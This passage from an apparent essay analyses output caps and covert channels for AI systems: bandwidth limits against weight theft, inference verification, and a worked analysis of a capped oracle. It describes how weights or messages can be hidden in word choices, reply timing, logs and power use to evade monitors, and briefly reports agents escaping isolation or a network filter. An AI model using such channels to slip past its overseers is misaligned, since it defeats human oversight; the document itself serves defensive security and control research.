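A modern language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), the same as Lampson's bill with amounts up to $999.99. An answer of 1,000 tokens, perhaps 750 English words, can carry up to about 16,600 bits.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed to match 1,000 tokens |
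|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 16,610 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | 10,480 |
| One of ten options | 10 | 3.32 | 5,000 |
| Probability from 0.100 to 0.999 | 900 | 9.8 | 1,693 |
| 1,000 tokens of free text | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | 16,610 | 1 |

The last figure is a ceiling, and the AI could reach it only by writing gibberish. An AI whose answers have to read naturally has far fewer choices. But even if it had only two equally natural options for each token, the answer could still carry 1,000 bits, which is enough for Millen's 512-bit encryption key with room to spare. (An AI's refusals and the time it takes to answer can carry further information.)

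A user could recover a long text from an AI limited to yes-or-no answers by asking "Is the first bit of your answer a 1?", then asking about the second bit, and so on. After 16,610 such questions, the user would have the equivalent of the free-text answer, including any manipulation in it. People therefore have to avoid asking such questions unless they also cap the AI's total output.

A capped AI can't explain its reasoning, draft a contract or write a program, but it can help people choose between options. The formula that limits how much harm it can do also limits how much it can help. If a random choice from N options would be right with probability p, the AI's advice can raise that to at most N × p. With ten options, the advice can make success or disaster at most ten times as likely. Loosening the cap raises both limits, so the cap is most worthwhile where a good answer is valuable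 and a bad one does little harm, as when a chemist chooses which of ten harmless compounds to test first.

*Contest*, an online competition, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Entrants had to specify how long each episode would last and how to calculate the oracle's reward by the end of it. This requirement makes it hard to ask, for example, which energy policy will work best over fifty years, because someone would have to estimate the result decades early. The oracle could run only once per episode, and entrants who wanted to use several oracles on the same problem had to explain why that would work.

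Later work treats confinement as one layer of protection among several. Turchin (2021) combined all the known ideas for confining an AI into a single model, based on the successive levels of defence that protect nuclear power plants. He considered confinement a poor solution by itself but thought it might stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. In a later online discussion, *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?*, he wrote that most of these ideas were unlikely to work now that many instances of chatbots existed, along with "open weight models", which anyone can download and run. Many copies of one AI can get around an output cap by each giving a short answer, like the two oracles with 5 bits, and a developer who has published a model cannot make the people who download it keep the cap.

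## Limits on outbound data at AI developers since 2024

A developer who keeps a model private has to protect its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Since 2024, efforts to prevent such theft have revived the bandwidth limit as a cap on the data that may leave the computers holding the weights. Engineers call this an egress bandwidth control, egress being outgoing traffic. It applies to all outgoing data, whereas the caps proposed for question-answering AIs restrict the choice of answers to limit their influence.

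### Why a large secret is easier to protect

In 2024 Adam Karvonen pointed out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that current models can have trillions of parameters (another word for weights), which amounts to terabytes of data. (An LLM is a large language model, and exfiltration means smuggling data out.) A terabyte is 10¹² bytes. If data can leave at no more than one megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, per second, a thief who used the whole allowance would need

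10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. The table gives the times for other rates and for smaller secrets.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights of 1 terabyte | Document of 1 megabyte | 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 0.01 seconds | 0.6 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1 second | 64 microseconds |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 100 seconds | 6.4 milliseconds |
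| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 22 hours | 5 seconds |

A limit of one megabyte per second is 80,000 times the rate that the Orange Book called "high", but stealing a terabyte at that speed would still take more than a week, so a security team would have time to notice. A thief stopped on the third day would have about a quarter of the file, which would probably be useless alone. The limit does not protect short secrets, such as Gligor's session keys.

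A cap on total outbound data is simpler still. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

A cap on outbound data has to cover all of a developer's servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own allowance of one megabyte per second, the attacker could take a terabyte in 100 seconds.

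A model's file size can also overstate how long a theft would take. Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that thieves could compress weights far below their normal size. Compressing a terabyte to a tenth of its size would cut the 11.6-day transfer to 28 hours.

### Whether customers need more data than the weights contain

A developer cannot set the limit below what its customers need. If customers receive a terabyte of text a day, the permitted traffic could carry out a one-terabyte model every day.

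Ryan Greenblatt set out the public argument for limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He estimated that a developer's best model would produce, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain, and perhaps less.

His estimate starts from a rule of thumb that developers train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. He then argues that a developer whose model wrote vastly more text than it had trained on would have done better to spend more on training. The model's output should therefore be at most ten or a hundred times the size of its training text. The estimate excludes users' questions because they are inbound data.

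Greenblatt's second step is to compress the answers. A weaker model, which the developer would not mind losing, runs both inside and outside the protected data centre. The strong model writes an answer inside, and the computers there send out only the information needed to reconstruct it with the weaker model. If the weaker model gave the correct next token a probability of p, sending that token takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token given a 93% probability takes about 0.1 bits. Greenblatt considers an average of 0.1 bits per token plausible but optimistic.

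For example, the weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters fill a terabyte. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, it trained on 20 trillion tokens, and it might write another 20 trillion for customers. That output would take up 40 terabytes at two bytes per token, but 250 gigabytes if compressed to 0.1 bits per token, a quarter of the size of the weights. The developer could then cap the model's lifetime output below the size of its weights. If the model wrote ten times as much, the compressed text would fill 2.5 terabytes, and a cap that allowed this would no longer guarantee that the output was too small to contain the weights.

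Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty and noted that developers have private information about it. He expected the scheme to work less well for cheaper models, which developers build to write enormous amounts of text. He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. He added that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

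In the LessWrong comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader considered a 0.64-terabyte model that leaked 128 bytes in each user session. At ten million sessions a month, leaking the whole model would take about 500 months (the reader's figure was 550). At a billion sessions a month, it would take about five. The reply was that the upload-limit method depends on the total output and the weights being of comparable size.

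Even if a model's total output exceeds the size of its weights, a thief can probably use only part of that output, because customers would notice if the answers became strange. Greenblatt also suggests regularly reordering the model's internal parts without changing its answers. Pieces stolen on different days then wouldn't fit together unless the thief worked out how to realign them.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches a later system that is closer to an output cap, with the strictest limit on the most capable model. That model answers questions through a bit-limited channel to a less capable "gateway" model, which writes the full text for the user. The restriction protects the strong model's weights, and it would also leave that model fewer ways to influence people.

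### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic announced egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems. They were part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, designed for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted the protections with its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them.

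Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" and "experimental" controls that limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the computing environments that hold its model weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after compromising much of Anthropic's network. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

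To limit the traffic, Anthropic's staff first had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. The company reported that this also helped them detect and respond to intrusions, a benefit the developers of multilevel systems would have recognized.

Anthropic did not publish a number for the limit. Secrecy may help, since a thief who knew the threshold could stay just under it, but it also prevents outsiders from doing the arithmetic in the table for Anthropic's models. The Orange Book's figures were public, so anyone could compare a system with them.

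The description of the controls comes from Anthropic itself. Outside auditors examined the initial design of its level 3 protections and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings or say whether they had tested the bandwidth limit. It said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The protections are not designed to stop some of the most capable thieves, namely state hackers who target the company specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

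Anthropic's later statements concern isolation and checking answers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On 19 October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models for users in such environments soon. It had put less effort into corresponding physical security. The public version of the roadmap omits details that might help attackers.

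### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the limit leaves room for customers' answers, an attacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the model's weights in them. The answers look normal, like the bill in Lampson's example. The attacker encodes the data in choices between equally natural words, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking whether the model would really have produced the words it appears to have produced. Their system, which they call inference verification (inference is the running of a trained model), works like this:

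1. A separate computer logs every question and answer, together with the version of the model and the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices the model makes while writing.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed.
3. The security team investigates significant differences.

The seed matters because language models choose words partly at random. For example, a model might give "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 40%. The computer then draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "large" if the number is below 0.6. The probabilities alone allow either word, but someone who also knows that the seed produced 0.35 can tell that the word should have been "large".

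Graphics processors complicate this check because they may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. One run might put the boundary between two words at 0.6001 and another at 0.5999, so a draw of 0.6000 would give a different word in each. Rinberg and colleagues found that this ambiguity affected only about 2% of tokens, so an attacker who wants to escape notice has to hide the message in those tokens.

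A verifier can limit the information hidden in an answer by restricting which tokens it accepts. If it would accept A different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ A hidden bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The limit for the whole answer is the sum over all its positions. If 98% of positions allow one token and 2% allow two, an answer of 1,000 tokens can hide at most 20 bits, compared with about 16,600 if the attacker could choose every token freely.

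Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For their main example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the information could be hidden, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

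Checking can be done with little compute. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the positions at once, which is several times faster than writing the answer word by word. It also needs to check only a sample of the answers. A terabyte a day at 2 kilobytes per answer is 500 million answers. If 1% of them contained hidden data, checking 100,000 at random would find about 1,000 of those.

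The result assumes that the attacker does not control the log, the verifier or the choice of sample, and has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of messages. The measurements come from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more an attacker could hide with prompts chosen to produce many ambiguous positions. They say that the method detects theft but does not prevent it, and is not sufficient by itself.

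### How often honest answers raise the alarm

The paper gives two different false alarm rates for its main result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. Because the classifier judges individual tokens, it would flag at least one token in an honest 500-token answer about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, and over 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

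Even the lower rate causes frequent false alarms if a single flagged token is enough to raise one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested this strict rule on simulated streams of 250 answers. The rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream and missed the simpler of the two kinds of leak tested. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed such a rule, since they let each developer decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

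The new method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer differs from the recomputed version in a way that rounding rarely causes, and falls otherwise. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at odds no better than fair, so the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in measuring the normal rate of differences, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay like those used to set the system up.

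The new alarm never went off on streams without a leak. It caught the simpler leak in every stream that had one, typically after 6 to 14 answers. When the attacker also knew the seeds, the results varied by model. The alarm always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model within 250 answers, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

At that undetected rate, 250 answers could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for four 512-bit keys, if each were about 280 tokens long, the average for honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take nearly a trillion such answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leakage to such rates could slow the theft of weights but does not protect small secrets.

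The follow-up is only a partial check on the earlier work, because Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers. Rinberg and colleagues published their code and used models that anyone can download, so independent researchers can repeat their tests, but they cannot do the same for Anthropic's own system. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic said that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It also said that it had begun cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and that the signing had caught one harmless fault.

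According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, that project aimed to detect attackers who secretly modify a model. Such a check may not catch hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues note that some existing methods check whether a text is consistent with a model but not whether the model's random choices produced it. Anthropic's public description does not make clear whether its prototype repeats those choices.

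### Routes that nobody counted

Limiting traffic and checking answers work only on data that leaves by a known route. Greenblatt wrote that a developer must also count side channels, such as the timing of messages, though he thought they were relatively easy to keep negligible.

In two events in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) communicated in ways their developer had not intended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the first independently and reported in August that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages with one another in July. The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's account, reported in September that an OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training on 20 September.

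## A covert channel analysis of a capped question-answering AI

Developers following Gligor's guide find every covert channel, calculate the most it can carry, handle it under a stated policy and test the result. The same steps work on an imaginary oracle with an output cap. Suppose a water company has a leak it cannot find. Its staff label four sections of pipe A to D and ask the oracle which one to dig up first. The oracle may reply only with one of those letters, so each answer carries log₂ 4, or 2, bits by design.

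That figure holds only if the staff write the options without the oracle's help. If another copy of the same AI drafted the four descriptions, each could hold hundreds of bits, and the letter would be a small part of the output.

### What the staff can observe

The oracle might also return a blank or a refusal. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank among their oracle's permitted answers. A blank carries information if the oracle can choose whether to give it. An oracle that can choose between four letters and a blank has five possible outputs, so its answer can carry up to 2.32 bits. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which deals with oracles whose predictions affect what they predict, treats an empty answer as a refusal and so as a "no-information baseline", but a blank fits that description only if the oracle had no choice about giving it.

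The staff also see when the reply arrives. If the reply can take up to a minute and their screen shows the time to the second, there are 5 × 60 = 300 combinations of reply and arrival time, or 8.23 bits, which is more than four times the design figure. If the screen showed milliseconds, there would be 300,000 combinations, or about 18.2 bits.

Timing is particularly useful for leaking secrets because the oracle can give the correct letter every time and encode its message in the second at which it answers. The choice of second alone carries up to 5.91 bits per answer, so 87 correct answers could carry Millen's 512-bit key. The oracle would not need the "ready" markers that Gligor describes for keeping a sender and receiver in step, since each question starts an exchange and each answer ends it.

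The timing of current language models reveals information about their text. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the language of an answer from how long it takes, because some languages typically need more tokens than others. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists further leaks through response times and packet lengths. In these attacks an outsider exploits accidental differences, so they don't show that a model can time its replies on purpose. But a model that writes out its reasoning before answering could delay a reply by writing more reasoning.

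The company's engineers can observe more than the staff can. Babcock and colleagues mention log files and graphs of power use as places where an AI might leave messages. Suppose the engineers can tell a crash from a blank, see the electricity used for each answer on a ten-step scale, and read a log entry of 80 characters made up of letters and spaces. The possibilities multiply as follows:

| What someone can observe | Combinations | Most bits per question |
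|---|---|---|
| One of four letters | 4 | 2 |
| The same, or a blank | 5 | 2.32 |
| Also the second of arrival | 300 | 8.23 |
| Also whether a missing answer was a crash | 360 | 8.49 |
| Also ten levels of electricity use | 3,600 | 11.8 |
| Also a log entry of 80 characters | 3,600 × 27⁸⁰ | 392 |

These are upper limits. A slow answer probably uses more electricity than a quick one, so the oracle could not produce every combination of response time and electricity use. The log entry accounts for nearly all of the total and is the easiest item to overlook, because engineers think of it as their own tool, not as output.

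### Three repairs

The first repair is to release every answer after a fixed delay. A small trusted program, called a gateway, collects the letter and shows it exactly 60 seconds after the question, even if the oracle finished in two. The delay is then always the same, so the staff's screen carries 2.32 bits again.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, use a related method to hide one customer's prompts from another, whereas the water company has to hide the oracle's own timing. Many services save work by reusing earlier calculations when two customers' prompts begin in the same way. A customer who gets a quick first word can therefore tell that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. Yan and Zhang's gateway delays the quick replies so they look like ordinary slow ones, while the processors go on serving other requests. In tests on three models, an attacker did little better than guessing,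 and customers waited less than under rival defences.

The second repair is a fixed rule for missing answers. If the gateway has no valid letter after 60 seconds, it shows A, so the staff put the cheapest or safest option first. A blank, a refusal and a crash then all look like an ordinary A, which leaves four possible outputs, or 2 bits. This is close to Lampson's masking rule, under which the customer determines what goes into a channel.

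Under a fixed rule, the staff cannot tell a recommendation from a default. If the oracle fails on 5% of questions, they will receive 50 defaults in every thousand answers without knowing which ones. They could instead write three real options and make the fourth "no recommendation". This would keep the limit at 2 bits and show them which questions had failed, but leave one fewer real option.

These two repairs don't affect the engineers' records, which still show when the oracle finished and whether it crashed. The third repair is therefore to show people only the answer while the oracle is in use. A trusted program could still report how many answers were missing from each batch of a thousand. That count has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry just under 10 bits, whereas showing people each blank answer would add about 322 bits over the same thousand questions.

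| Stage | Screen, bits per question | Screen, 1,000 questions | Screen and records, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 8.23 | 8,229 | About 392,000 |
| Fixed release time | 2.32 | 2,322 | About 392,000 |
| Fixed rule for missing answers | 2 | 2,000 | About 392,000 |
| People see only the answer | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last step is testing. Gligor accepts engineering estimates of a channel's speed before the repairs but requires measurements afterwards. The company could replace the oracle with a test program that tries to send a known message by stalling, refusing and crashing, and check whether anyone at the screen can recover it. This would catch a gateway that released slow answers a few milliseconds behind schedule, but it would test only the signals the programmer thought of.

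### A thousand questions and one bit per second

The Orange Book accepted a covert channel of 1 bit per second in most settings. Such a channel passes 86,400 bits a day and would pass the repaired oracle's 2,000 bits in 33 minutes. Over a thousand questions, the unrepaired oracle could pass as much through the staff's screen as the channel does in 2 hours and 17 minutes, and as much through the screen and records together as the channel does in four and a half days.

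The rate also depends on how fast people ask. After the repairs, the oracle answers one question a minute, so it carries 0.033 bits per second, which is below even the 0.1 at which the Orange Book began to recommend auditing. Before the repairs, the staff could ask the next question as soon as they had an answer. Millen's method then gives the number of messages that last t seconds as

N(t) = 5N(t − 1) + 5N(t − 2) + ... + 5N(t − 60).

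This count grows by a factor of almost exactly 6 every second, so the capacity is log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits per second. To reach it, the oracle would reply within the first second five times out of six and rarely take longer than two seconds. It would then pass only 3.1 bits per question, with each question taking 1.2 seconds on average. An oracle equally likely to reply in any of the sixty seconds would pass 8.23 bits per question but only 0.27 bits per second. The slow, evenly spread replies therefore leak more if the company limits the number of questions, while the quick replies leak more if it limits only the hours of use.

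When several copies of the oracle run at once, their rates add together. Thirty repaired copies would carry a total of 1 bit per second, or 43,200 answers a day.

### Where the comparison holds

Finding every channel is as hard here as it was in earlier systems. An analyst who counted only the letters would have put the oracle's output at 2 bits, when the engineers could see 392. Language model services have since acquired channels that their designers presumably did not intend. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one in services that speed up replies by having a small model draft several words ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects. Packet sizes and the boundaries between bursts of work show how many drafted words the main model accepted, which let attackers identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents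 also exchanged messages by a route that the developer had not intended.

Accumulation over many uses is also as much of a problem as it was for operating systems, and a second line of research makes it possible to measure the problem. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studied quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. An AI using this method ranks the actions that people have demonstrated by their score on its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. It therefore chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as people did. For q = 1/4 the factor is 4, which matches the N × h limit on the harm that an oracle with four options can do.

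This limit holds over a thousand questions if each answer does its harm separately, because the total harm from digging in the wrong places is at most four times what random digging would cause. It fails if the answers interact. Suppose the company instead asks each day which of four chemicals to add to its drinking water, and two of them are harmless alone but poisonous together. The oracle is then choosing a sequence, and ten questions allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, so the limit is as useless as it is for a single 20-bit answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle that cares about its reward over several questions is much like several oracles that each answer one. Their remedy of checking each answer before asking the next would catch a wrong pipe, but it would miss a chemical that is harmless until the second one is added, unless the staff also checked it against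 everything already in the water.

The repairs also burden honest users, as the delays on Secure Xenix did. If the staff ask one question at a time, a thousand answers take 16 hours and 40 minutes, although an oracle that needs five seconds per answer could finish in under an hour and a half. The engineers lose the records they would use to diagnose faults, and the staff get no explanation with the letter. Carey's experiments suggest that tight restrictions can also remove most of the benefit. In three simulated tasks, programs that only maximized their score found ways to cheat, and the restricted programs did better by the designer's true standard. But in two of the tasks, the restricted programs did somewhat worse than a program that just imitated people. In the third, only the most selective version, which copied the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat imitation. The programs controlled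 vehicles, bodies and pinball tables, so the parallel with an oracle is loose.

Finally, a single limit suits oracles no better than it suited multilevel systems. An oracle would need a separate limit for each kind of question, much as Gligor wanted one for each site. Two bits are a reasonable allowance for choosing where to dig but could be reckless for choosing what to put in the water. The people who write the options are in a good position to set each limit.

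### Where the comparison weakens

The cap, like a limit on Lampson's bill, applies to an intended output, so the staff can check it by counting four letters, without timing anything. The speed of a covert channel changed with the hardware, but a faster computer will not increase the number of letters allowed. It may, however, lead people to ask more questions.

The kind of harm is different too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety if its aims conflict with those of its users. The danger is then the AI's influence on its users. An engineer can calculate how long a 512-bit key is safe by dividing its length by the channel's speed, but influence has no fixed length, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

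The water company could lose control of its digging to a single pair of bits. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, analyse a sender who knows the facts and may use only k different messages to influence a reader. The sender announces in advance how it will turn facts into messages. The reader knows this rule, works out the probabilities correctly and acts in the reader's own interest. Their formulas apply to a case like the following:

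- The leak is equally likely to be in any of eight sections.
- The company digs only if it is at least 50% sure of the section, and otherwise does nothing.
- The oracle gains whenever the company digs, wherever the leak is.

With two messages, the oracle's best plan is to name section 1 or recommend doing nothing. It names section 1 whenever the leak is there, which is one eighth of all cases, and in another eighth of all cases, where the leak is elsewhere. When the oracle names section 1, the company is exactly 50% sure the leak is there, so it digs 25% of the time. With three messages, the company digs 50% of the time.

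With four messages the oracle's influence is 100%. The oracle names sections 1 to 4 correctly when the leak is in one of them, and names one of those four at random when the leak is in sections 5 to 8. Each name is right half the time, which is just enough to make the company dig. Raising the cap from 1 bit to 2 therefore quadruples the oracle's influence. Raising it further adds nothing, because the company already digs every time.

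If the staff needed to be 60% sure before digging, four messages would get them to dig only 62.5% of the time, and getting them to dig every time would take five. The safe cap depends on how cautious the readers are, which can't be learned by analyzing the machine.

Aybas and Turkel also prove that, in any problem of this kind, giving a sender with k messages one more improves its result by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1), if the worst possible result is counted as zero. A fifth output, such as a blank, can thus improve what an oracle achieves with four letters by up to two-thirds, although it increases the number of bits by only 16%. If the readers had only four possible actions, a fifth output would add nothing, and even a long essay would give the oracle no more influence than four letters, because a sender never needs more messages than the reader has actions.

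The theory assumes a reader who knows the oracle's rule and calculates perfectly. Real staff would not know the rule, so an oracle with a good record could probably get them to dig more often than the facts justified, while a suspicious team might ignore it. The results do not give a value for K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and suggest that no single length separates safe answers from dangerous ones.

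An answer can also change the facts it describes. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an oracle predicted the profits of imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. One company would have earned 6 without a prediction, but it earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. The question about the leak meets this condition, because the water escapes from the same place whatever the oracle answers.

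The receiver also differs. The water company's staff have not agreed on a code with the oracle, so a reply after 37 seconds means nothing to them. An analyst concerned about leaks should count all 8.23 bits, because someone who can read the screen or the log may know the code. An analyst concerned about influence can ignore most of the timing bits, although the staff may take a long pause as a sign of doubt. If they notice only whether a reply was quick or slow, there are ten combinations of answer and speed, or 3.32 bits.

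A covert channel needs a spy's program at both ends, but the oracle needs only a reader who follows its advice, and the company bought it for that advice. The staff defined what the oracle's letter means, so they can understand it without a code and will probably act on it.

### Easier to enforce, harder to set

An output cap is arguably easier to enforce than the old limits because the gateway is simple. It only has to accept a letter, replace anything else and hold the answer until a set time. This could be done in about a page of code, which a colleague could check line by line. The delays in multilevel systems, by contrast, had to cover every route to a shared variable. The gateway can also cap the total output by stopping after a thousand questions, whereas the Orange Book set no limit on the total.

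Auditing is also simpler, at least for the letters. A thousand answers fill 250 bytes, and the company can keep all of them, whereas it was often impossible to tell from old audit logs which channel a program had used. Recognizing a harmful answer is harder, because a deliberately bad letter looks the same as an honest mistake. For questions whose answers are hard to judge, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one and comparing the results. The company could likewise sometimes dig at a random section, but an oracle that misbehaved only on the rare important question would pass this test.

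But the gateway controls only what passes through it. The computer behind it still has caches, a memory bus and a power supply, and a company that rents the computer from a cloud provider may share some of these with other customers. Limiting any channel other than the answer letter is as hard as it would be without the gateway. The gateway also doesn't prevent a manager from asking for forty answer options instead of four.

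The counterargument is that nobody knows which number the gateway should enforce. Gligor could derive a limit from the length and lifetime of a session key, and an official who approved a multilevel system knew what a leak would consist of. Someone setting a cap on influence has no such figures and a less clear idea of the harm. In the digging example, the oracle's power over the company rose from 25% to 100% between 1 bit and 2, and a small change in the staff's caution moved the point at which that power peaked.

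The old limits also rested on guesses about the secrets and the auditors, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The company can also avoid estimating K. If digging up the wrong section costs at most $20,000, no letter can cost more than that, however cleverly the oracle chooses it, and a thousand wrong letters cost at most $20 million. The staff can decide whether they could bear that loss before they ask anything. They cannot make the same calculation for the drinking water, because the harm depends on which chemicals meet in the pipes. A gateway that held the oracle to exactly 2 bits would let the second chemical through as readily as the first.
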